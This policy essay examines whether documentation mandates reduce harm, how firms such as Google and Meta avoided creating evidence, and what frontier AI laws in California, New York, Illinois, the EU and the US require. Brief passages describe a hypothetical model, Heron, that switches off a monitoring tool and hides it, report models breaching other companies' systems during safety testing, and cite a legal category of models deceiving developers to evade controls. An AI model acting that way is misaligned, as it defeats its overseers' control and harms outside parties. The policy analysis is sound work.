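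The main weakness is that both studies measure pollution with figures that the plants themselves report to a national database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The second study warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A plant that tracks its chemicals more closely might discover releases it had missed, while one that expects a regulator to question high numbers might choose a method that gives lower estimates. Total pounds are also a crude measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others.

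Misreporting could explain the result only if plants in states with planning laws had become more inclined than plants elsewhere to understate their releases. That is possible, but the rise in source reduction makes it less likely. Plants also have a financial reason to follow through on their plans, because those that use less of a chemical spend less on buying it and disposing of the waste. Coglianese and Lazer argued that a duty to plan can be enough when a firm would profit from what it finds.

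### Banks' reports of suspicious customers

American banks must send the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. Banks that fail to report can face large fines. The number of reports rose from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019, according to Gao et al. (2022). The increase might mean banks have become better at spotting criminals, or that they report anything that could get them into trouble.

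In the model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011), banks monitor transactions and government agencies use their reports to decide whom to investigate. When the fine for not reporting a transaction is too high, banks report ones that are only slightly suspicious. Investigators then learn less from each report, which can leave them worse off.

For example, suppose a report costs a bank $200 in staff time, and the authorities have a 1% chance of catching a laundered payment the bank didn't report. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting a laundered payment costs the bank $10,000 on average. The bank will therefore report any payment with more than a 2% chance of being laundered. Raising the fine to $10 million lowers that threshold to 0.2%.

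Suppose that banks see 1,000 payments that each have a 20% chance of being laundered and 50,000 that each have a 0.5% chance. With the smaller fine, banks report only the first group, and investigators who have time for 500 reports find about 100 laundered payments. With the larger fine, banks report all 51,000. The reports then cover about 450 laundered payments instead of 200, but investigators who pick 500 reports at random find only about four.

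The example assumes that investigators can't tell a strong report from a weak one. If banks ranked their reports, or software could sort them well, the extra 50,000 would do much less damage. But banks have little reason to rank them honestly, because a low ranking looks bad if the payment turns out to be money laundering.

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found much the same pattern across countries. The US and Europe had both tried to reduce unnecessary reports of suspected money laundering by letting banks judge the risk instead of following fixed reporting rules. In most countries the number of reports rose anyway and their quality fell, because banks feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands got fewer reports and better information, which Unger and van Waarden attribute to legal institutions and a culture that other countries can't easily copy.

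*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) complicates the theory. It used confidential data on the number and quality of Italian banks' reports to compare changes at banks that the authorities had inspected on site with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

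Takáts assumed that banks respond to the risk of a fine for each laundered payment they fail to report. An inspector can also look at how a bank's staff decide what to report and criticize a careless process, even if no one has found a laundered payment. That may push banks to examine payments more carefully instead of simply lowering their threshold for reporting, although the Italian study doesn't test this explanation. Inspectors also didn't choose banks at random, so the inspected banks may have been changing for other reasons.

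None of these studies measures how much money criminals laundered. A bank can file excellent reports that no one acts on, and criminals can move to a less careful bank.

### Inspections without a records rule

The five mandates leave open how much a regulator could achieve by watching directly. California's workplace safety agency provided an unusually good test because it randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

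Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or firms' chances of staying in business.

Workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, so the two groups should have been about equally safe beforehand, unlike the workplaces in the studies of voluntary safety standards. The study counts only reported injuries, but an inspection seems more likely to make a firm report injuries than hide them, so the true effect may be larger than 9%. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only one state's program and fairly common injuries. Inspectors can see hazards such as an unguarded saw, and factories have enough accidents to detect a 9% drop.

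The same researchers later ran a larger randomized trial of a federal program, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The program sends inspectors to workplaces with some of the highest injury rates in the country, two to four times the national average. Even this direct monitoring uses compulsory records, because the agency chooses which workplaces to inspect from the injury data employers must keep.

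### How far each mandate got

The table places each case on the five-step ladder: a document exists (1), is accurate (2), changes how people organize their work (3), changes their decisions (4) and reduces harm (5).

| Case | Who checked | Furthest step with evidence | What happened to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic driving logs | Roadside inspectors | 4: drivers broke the hours rules less often | Crashes did not fall and may have risen |
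| WHO checklist at eight hospitals | Full-time data collectors | 5, but with no control group | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario's checklist reporting | The hospitals themselves | 1: nearly every hospital reported near-perfect use | No significant change |
| Section 404 financial controls | Outside auditors | 4: small companies reported earnings more conservatively | Not measured directly; small companies lost value |
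| Pollution-prevention plans | Mostly the plants themselves | 5, using the plants' own figures | Releases fell by more than at other plants |
| Suspicious activity reports | Bank regulators | 2: in Italy, inspections produced more good reports as well as weak ones | Not measured |
| Random workplace inspections (no records duty) | Government inspectors | 5 | 9% fewer injuries |

In most cases where people changed their behavior, someone outside the organization could have caught them if they hadn't. Truckers complied more as the FMCSA enforced more strictly, and Italian banks responded most when an inspection had consequences. Ontario published its hospitals' figures but did not independently check them, and a nurse could record a checklist as completed in a few seconds whether or not the team had gone through it. By Sanchirico's reasoning, that record was nearly worthless as evidence because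 a false one took no more effort to make than a true one. Falsifying an electronic log takes more effort, although Triton showed that a carrier can do it.

The pollution plans are an exception, since regulators had few ways to check the plans or the releases. The most likely explanation is that the plants benefited from what they found. Regulators with weak checks can't rely on such a benefit when the safer choice costs money, as it does for a trucker paid by the mile.

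An outside check is also not enough if the record measures the wrong thing. The logs made drivers rest more, but crashes depend on speed as well as fatigue, and the mandate left drivers with a reason to speed. Pounds of chemicals released are a much closer measure of the harm that the planning laws were meant to reduce. Unguarded machines are also closely tied to the injuries that workplace inspections were meant to prevent, which may be why the inspections reduced injuries.

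Inspections have the strongest evidence of the seven cases, partly because their effect is concentrated at the workplaces inspected, where it is easier to detect. Suppose inspectors visit 1% of workplaces a year and reduce injuries there by 9%. Injuries across all workplaces would fall by 0.09%, plus any reduction elsewhere from fear of a visit. A records rule that reduced injuries by only 0.5% at every workplace would prevent more than five times as many injuries as the visits themselves, but a study like Ontario's would almost certainly find no significant change.

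## Do compulsory records make people write less down?

Hospitals and truckers could get around a records rule by filling in the required form dishonestly. A company can also fill in the form honestly but write down less of everything else, such as an engineer's doubts about a product launch. A regulator who reads only the required records would probably not notice.

How much a company can cut its records depends on how much it has to write down to function. In *Criminal Recordkeeping*, the legal scholar Andrew Jennings (2024) argues that even drug gangs and corporate fraudsters keep books that could send their managers to prison, because they can't run their operations without them.

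### Records a business needs

Jennings gives the example of a sales executive who bribes customers. The executive can remember a single bribe. If she pays several people in installments, she needs a ledger of whom she paid and when, or she won't know whether she is getting what she paid for. If her colleagues start paying bribes too, each of them needs a ledger, and somebody has to combine them. In Jennings's terms, complexity makes a business create records and longevity makes it keep them. The finance chief of Bankrate, an American company, managed an accounting fraud with a spreadsheet of its "cushion".

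Jennings also distinguishes the risk of creating a record from the risk of keeping it. In a lawful company doing lawful work, creating records attracts little suspicion, but destroying them is hard because of backups, retention policies and colleagues who refuse to help. It is therefore easier to avoid leaving evidence by not writing it down than by destroying it later.

The examples supporting this theory come from people whose records came to light. Gangs that kept no written records would be harder to find.

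Jennings doesn't discuss AI developers, but the theory leads to a fairly clear prediction about them. Training a large model takes many people months of work and a great deal of computing. The company can't do without its code, the settings of each training run, or the scores that show whether a new version is better than the last. Engineers who join later will need these records too.

An AI developer can operate without a written account of why executives judged a risk acceptable, a researcher's estimate of the odds of serious misuse, or a study of a harm that no product team plans to fix. A few people can remember a decision, and work continues whether or not anyone wrote down the objections.

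So if outsiders start reading a developer's files, employees will probably keep nearly all the technical records but write down less about their judgments and doubts. After an accident, an investigator might find the score on a safety test but no record of the argument over whether to trust it. Companies might also drop some safety tests. Employees need a test's score to do their jobs if the company's safety framework ties a launch to it, but the company loses little by dropping a test that nothing depends on.

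### How people avoid leaving evidence

The simplest way to avoid creating a record is to talk. Financial regulators built their recordkeeping rules around written messages and left out most speech, although the CFTC requires some firms to record phone calls that lead to trades. A banker who calls a client instead of texting usually leaves no record. But talking works badly in a large organization. If 200 people have to act on a decision, someone will write it down. Software that transcribes meetings is also turning more speech into text.

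Disappearing messages let people write without leaving a lasting record. Bank employees got much the same result by texting on their own phones.

Employees can also copy a lawyer into an email just to try to keep it out of court, because US law generally lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks legal advice. In its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022), the Justice Department accused Google of repeatedly telling employees to do this. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later admitted marking emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential, according to court filings collected in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. Edelman is a longtime critic of Google and has worked for Microsoft, but the collection quotes the filings at length.

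The last method is not to run the study, because a company that never measures a harm has no result to delete or withhold under legal privilege.

### Google's deleted chats

In a September 2008 memo, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, asked employees to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics". The memo mentioned the company's significant legal and regulatory matters and announced that Google would stop saving some instant messages by default. Later, company training described these chats as better than email because Google did not retain them in the same way.

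According to a 2023 Justice Department motion, Google set all one-on-one chats to "history off" by default, which deleted them after 24 hours. Companies can usually delete old messages legally, but they must preserve relevant evidence when they expect a lawsuit. Google relied on each employee to turn history on when a chat related to a case.

Few Google employees seem to have switched on their chat history. An expert hired by Texas and other states that sued Google over advertising examined logs of employees' chats and found that Google had lost at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87%. None of the employees in the logs had personally switched the history on during that period.

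Three federal judges have ruled on the practice in trials against Google. The first, James Donato, heard a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over Google's app store. Google had said that the deleted messages weren't substantive and had called any suggestion that it failed to preserve evidence "simply wrong," according to Legal Dive. After a hearing with witnesses, Donato found that Google had willfully failed to keep relevant and substantive chats.

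Donato then instructed the jury that Google had deleted chats "with the intent to prevent their use in litigation" and that jurors "may infer" that the messages would have hurt Google's case, as quoted in The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell the jury* (2023). Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

The jury found unanimously for Epic, but it had heard 45 witnesses and the court had admitted more than 300 documents, so nobody can tell how much the instruction mattered. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), Donato wrote that the trial had brought out "even more troubling evidence" that employees had improperly claimed legal privilege and that there was a widespread understanding inside Google that people should discuss sensitive topics in ways that avoided preservation.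 An appeals court rejected Google's challenge to the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025).

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized internet search, but he did not sanction the company over the chats. According to JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions*, he had enough evidence to find a violation without them and considered Google's intent irrelevant to the claims. He warned in the ruling that a company that leaves preserving evidence to its employees "does so at its own peril."

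Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in April 2025, in the government's case over Google's advertising technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, she wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable" but saw no need for a sanction because the government had won on the available evidence. However, she sided with Google on the market for advertisers' tools, where the missing chats could have made a difference. They may not have, since her reasoning there was about the choices open to advertisers, and Google's internal chats might have contained little about those.

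### Meta's research on children

When a company deletes a message, a log may still show that it existed, but a study that never happened leaves no such trace. Evidence of it has to come from the people who wanted to run it.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook (now Meta) employee, told Congress that the company's products harmed teenagers' mental health. Four years later, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had responded by having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Two of the six testified to a Senate subcommittee.

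One was Jason Sattizahn, who led research on the safety of Meta's virtual-reality headsets. In one study there, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Sattizahn testified in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm because the answers were too "risky" to know. He also described an arrangement in which outside contractors held reports of harm to users so that Meta could say it was unaware of them.

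The other witness was Cayce Savage, whom Meta hired in 2022 as its first researcher dedicated to children's safety in virtual reality. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she could not tell senators what share of children experienced harm there, because Meta had not allowed the research. A lawyer checked her reports for anything that might create "risk" if the reports became public. Savage believed Meta would not have allowed reports from early 2022 to be published even a year later.

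Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative." It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022 and denied that its lawyers edited results. One allegation was that Meta had erased evidence of adults sexually exploiting children. A spokesperson replied that privacy rules require companies to delete information they collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.

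Sattizahn (2025) answered in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the researchers had interviewed a mother with her consent and had collected nothing that identified the child. The researchers who came forward had done many of the 180 studies.

Meta could have approved 180 studies and still removed the questions it least wanted answered, so the number doesn't settle the dispute. A better test would be to compare proposed studies with approved ones, and draft reports with final ones. The six researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents, which makes their account hard to dismiss, but a Senate hearing doesn't determine whether they or Meta are right.

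### Do people become less candid?

Google was worried about lawsuits, and Meta, according to the researchers, was worried about leaks and Congress. Neither company was responding to a documentation mandate, so the two cases are evidence of how companies behave when outsiders might read their internal records. A mandate that lets regulators or the public read those records could have the same effect, while also increasing the number of documents.

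Judge Mehta saw signs of such an effect at Google. He wrote that the search case lacked the blunt messages found in the earlier case against Microsoft because Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence." Savage's account makes a comparison over time, but it depends on one person's view of what lawyers would have allowed.

Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee had long taped its meetings, but many members didn't know that the staff kept the transcripts. In 1993 the Fed decided to publish them after a five-year delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after the change. The researchers expected newer members to react most strongly because they had more of a reputation to build. These members came better prepared,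 but they also became more inclined to go along with the group. The researchers judged the effect on preparation to be larger.

However, the Fed's members had to keep attending the meetings, which were still taped. Company employees can usually find somewhere else to talk, as Google's did. Texas estimated that each Google employee relevant to its lawsuit sent and received about 20,000 chat messages a year, so they were still writing, but in chats they expected to be deleted. Some frank documents survived anyway. Epic's lawyers found one that described how to keep Google's app store dominant on Android phones as an "existential question."

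On this evidence, scrutiny probably moves people's frankest remarks elsewhere more than it silences them. But the known cases overrepresent failed attempts to avoid leaving evidence, because a company that succeeded would not appear among them. For AI safety, the Meta allegations are more worrying, because investigators can ask witnesses about a deleted conversation but cannot recover the result of a test that the company never ran.

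### Remedies

An adverse inference makes deleting evidence less attractive, just as a presumption against companies with no test record restores the penalty for skipping a test. But courts don't apply it reliably. Suppose a company faces a $5 billion lawsuit, and deleting its chats would cut its chance of losing from 80% to 60%. Deletion would then save it $1 billion on average. If a court catches the deletion half the time and the adverse inference only restores the 80% chance of losing, the company still gains $500 million on average. In this example, the inference would have to make losing certain to remove the gain.

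The threat is also limited to evidence that a company had a duty to keep. For lost electronic records, federal courts can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. Jennings points to a harsher criminal provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal matter, even if no investigation has begun. Neither rule applies to an employee who followed the training and never wrote the message.

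Jennings also proposes rewards, such as shorter sentences for criminals who kept their records and handed them over. A regulator could adapt this by reducing penalties for a developer whose files include objections from its staff. Jennings's recommendation to make records harder to create suits bribery rings but would backfire here, since the public wants a developer's employees to write down their doubts.

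Legislators can require companies to run studies they would rather avoid and to record the results, but then the law has to specify what those studies must measure. The shortened questionnaire that Sattizahn described would have satisfied a duty simply to survey users about safety. If the regulator writes the questions, it needs to know which harms to ask about, and the company usually knows more about them than the regulator does.

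Trial registration partly solves the problem of missing results in medicine. US law requires the sponsors of most later-stage drug trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, so if a sponsor withholds a bad result, the register shows a trial with no results. Registration would work less well for AI tests that take only an afternoon, because a developer could try a test informally and register it only if it expected a good result.

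Aviation regulators went further and gave up some of their power to punish. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier and had told their airline, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

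A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sends NASA a report gets back a dated receipt, and NASA removes the names before analyzing the report. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still find that the pilot committed a violation. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years.

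The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. As with hospital incident counts, the total can't show whether flying is getting safer, because reporting is voluntary. But the system does give people a reason to describe mistakes that nobody else saw.

AI companies would be harder to fit into such a system. There are so few frontier developers that a description of an unusual model could identify the company even without its name. The immunity also covers honest mistakes, but a decision not to run a study is deliberate. A pilot mainly needs protection from the FAA, while a researcher whose manager has blocked a test needs protection from the employer. If only four people knew about the proposed test, removing the researcher's name from the report would do little to hide who wrote it.

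## What must frontier AI developers document today?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and regulators have been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and follow a safety framework.

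The American state laws mostly require developers to publish or file summaries, and only the EU's rules require them to keep most of the underlying records.

### California

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases one. The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue in 2026 would avoid them throughout 2027, however fast it grew.

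Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so a developer that seldom uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying that. Developers must review the framework at least once a year.

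Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but most need to give only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. The start-up with $400 million in revenue could release a very capable model with a report that does not mention the model's risks.

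Large developers must file their internal-deployment summaries with the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped its requirement to publicly disclose the assessments behind these summaries, according to California Assembly analysts. The final law exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to know.

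The 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents applies to every frontier developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
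- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer may redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The law requires the developer to keep the full versions, but no other records.

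SB 53 also gives some protection to a researcher whose manager has blocked a safety test. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the company committed to the test in its framework, blocking it is a violation. Otherwise, the researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose such a danger, which is harder to establish without the test results.

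Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. The protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill, so it does not protect outside testers.

### New York and Illinois

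Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version uses California's computing and revenue thresholds, and its duties to create and publish a framework and a release report are nearly identical to California's.

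New York's requirements differ from California's mainly in what developers must file. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A developer needs that office's agreement to file its internal-deployment summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set its own schedule. Large developers must also file an ownership statement and renew it every two years. The act has no section on whistleblowers.

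The new office can also write regulations, including extra reporting or publication requirements. This may be New York's most important difference from California, because the office could require more detailed records without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by becoming the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirements to file incident reports and internal-deployment summaries and to publish release reports begin in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028. From then on, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

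The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. The developer must retain the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and file the redacted copy with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

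The private auditor may therefore see more than the state does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, though a developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. Auditors check compliance with the act, including whether the developer followed its own framework, but they don't have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

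California's SB 53 does not require audits, but the state has started to prepare for them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The other creates a register of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

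### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have a lower threshold than the American laws. Every provider must create technical documentation and keep it up to date. Signatories to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* agree to give relevant information to companies that build products on the model and, on request, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

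Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk." The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the act's threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet these duties. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help developers demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not sign must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

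According to BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that has signed the code must file a Model Report with the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report must explain how the developer identified, analyzed and reduced systemic risks. The developer must also report incidents, within two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

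The Code requires signatories to keep far more records than any of the American laws do. They must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code's publication requirements are weaker. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to reduce risks, and models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. European regulators can therefore learn more than Californian ones, though the European public may learn less than Californians do.

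The AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Under the act, the Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, test the model itself. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

### The US federal government

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The original accord had four commitments and no dates. On December 3, the White House announced deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027,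 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment to announce the plan involves publishing something, while most of the other commitments concern how a company organizes its work. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still have no audit report a year later.

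The government also examines some models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access up to 30 days in advance (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The White House has kept the evaluation framework private, and critics worry that this gives an advantage to the companies that have seen it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). A smaller developer can't easily prepare the right records for an evaluation whose criteria it hasn't seen.

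Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let stronger state laws stand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when a model causes unintended harm to third parties. It comes closest to direct monitoring, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

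### One model from training to release

Suppose a San Francisco company called Northgate has $2 billion in annual revenue. It has released large models before, so its safety framework is already on its website. It has signed the EU Code but not the White House Accord. On January 11, 2027, it starts training a model called Heron, which it knows will use 2 × 10^26 operations.

Northgate assesses Heron's risks on April 2, and 300 engineers start using it to write code on April 5. On May 10 the staff conclude that Heron switched off a monitoring tool and hid this, in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. Northgate fixes the problem and releases Heron on September 1.

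| When | Document | Duty | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 1, 2027 | Ownership statements | File | New York and Illinois agencies |
| By January 25 | Notice that Heron will cross the EU threshold | File | European Commission |
| By May 13 | Incident report | File | New York's new office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| By May 25 | Incident report | File | California's Office of Emergency Services |
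| June 30 | Summary of the internal-deployment assessment | File | Agencies in all three states |
| August 2 | None; early access to Heron | Voluntary | Federal evaluators |
| By September 1 | Model Report | Create and file | EU AI Office |
| By September 1 | System card with risk summaries | Create and publish | Anyone |
| By September 1 | Technical documentation | Create and keep current | Companies building on Heron; AI Office on request |
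| During 2028 | First Illinois audit report | Create, retain, file and publish | The auditor and Northgate in full; everyone else with redactions |
| Until September 2032 | Full versions of redacted documents | Retain | Possibly nobody |
| Until at least September 2037 | Safety records under the EU Code | Retain | AI Office on request |

The table has no entry for April 5 because no law requires Northgate to file or publish anything when internal use begins. If Northgate files its summaries at the end of each quarter, state officials receive the one covering Heron 86 days after the engineers start using it. They would have learned of Heron earlier, but only because something went wrong in May. The public has to wait until September 1, almost five months after internal use began.

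Even if a summary alarms the Office of Emergency Services in June, SB 53 does not let the office order Northgate to shut a model down. The law does let the attorney general sue for a penalty if Northgate broke its own framework.

One system card can meet most of the publication duties in all three states. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to help outsiders check the company's claims. This format makes summaries easy to compare by computer, but outsiders still can't check them against test logs that the company hasn't published.

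### Terms the developer defines for itself

After September, Northgate might improve Heron's ability to plan chemistry experiments. SB 53 requires a new release report if the change makes Heron a "substantially modified version," but does not define that phrase. The law does require Northgate to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Northgate could set a high threshold and then truthfully say that the new version did not meet it.

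The law also requires the framework to cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, but it does not define "extensively." Northgate might reasonably decide that use by 300 engineers is extensive, or that only use by its whole workforce is.

A developer can also change its promises. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. Read literally, the law would let a company drop a promised test on March 1, release a model without it on March 10 and publish the change on March 31. The company could not make false statements in its release report, but it would not have to warn anyone in advance. A regulator or court might interpret the law more strictly.

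*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out laws like SB 53, lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California still has to make. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but only for "frontier model" and the two categories of developer.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

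California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many events that a regulator would want to know about. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so if a thief copies Heron's weights and nobody is injured or killed, Northgate probably does not have to tell the state. The thief may use the model to cause harm much later, when it is too late for the state to warn anyone. The EU's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would probably cover the theft.

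Nolan reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Under SB 53, such a breach would count as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury, caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or involved the model deceiving its own developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. A $5 million loss at the other company would not be enough by itself.

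### Internal deployment

The American laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a release report does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. The quarterly summaries are meant to fill this gap. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become a formality that companies file even when nothing has changed.

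SB 53 requires developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. It couldn't do this forever, because its framework has to describe how it assesses internal risks, but the law does not say how often it must assess them.

The EU's position is less clear. An introductory passage of the AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Heron would be covered eventually because Northgate plans to sell it in Europe. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research could plausibly argue that it has no obligations to the AI Office.

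### What a regulator can demand to see

Ziosi describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies can check their claims. But the law gives the government few ways to do so. It creates no inspectors, requires no audits, and does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the assessment behind a company's summary. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

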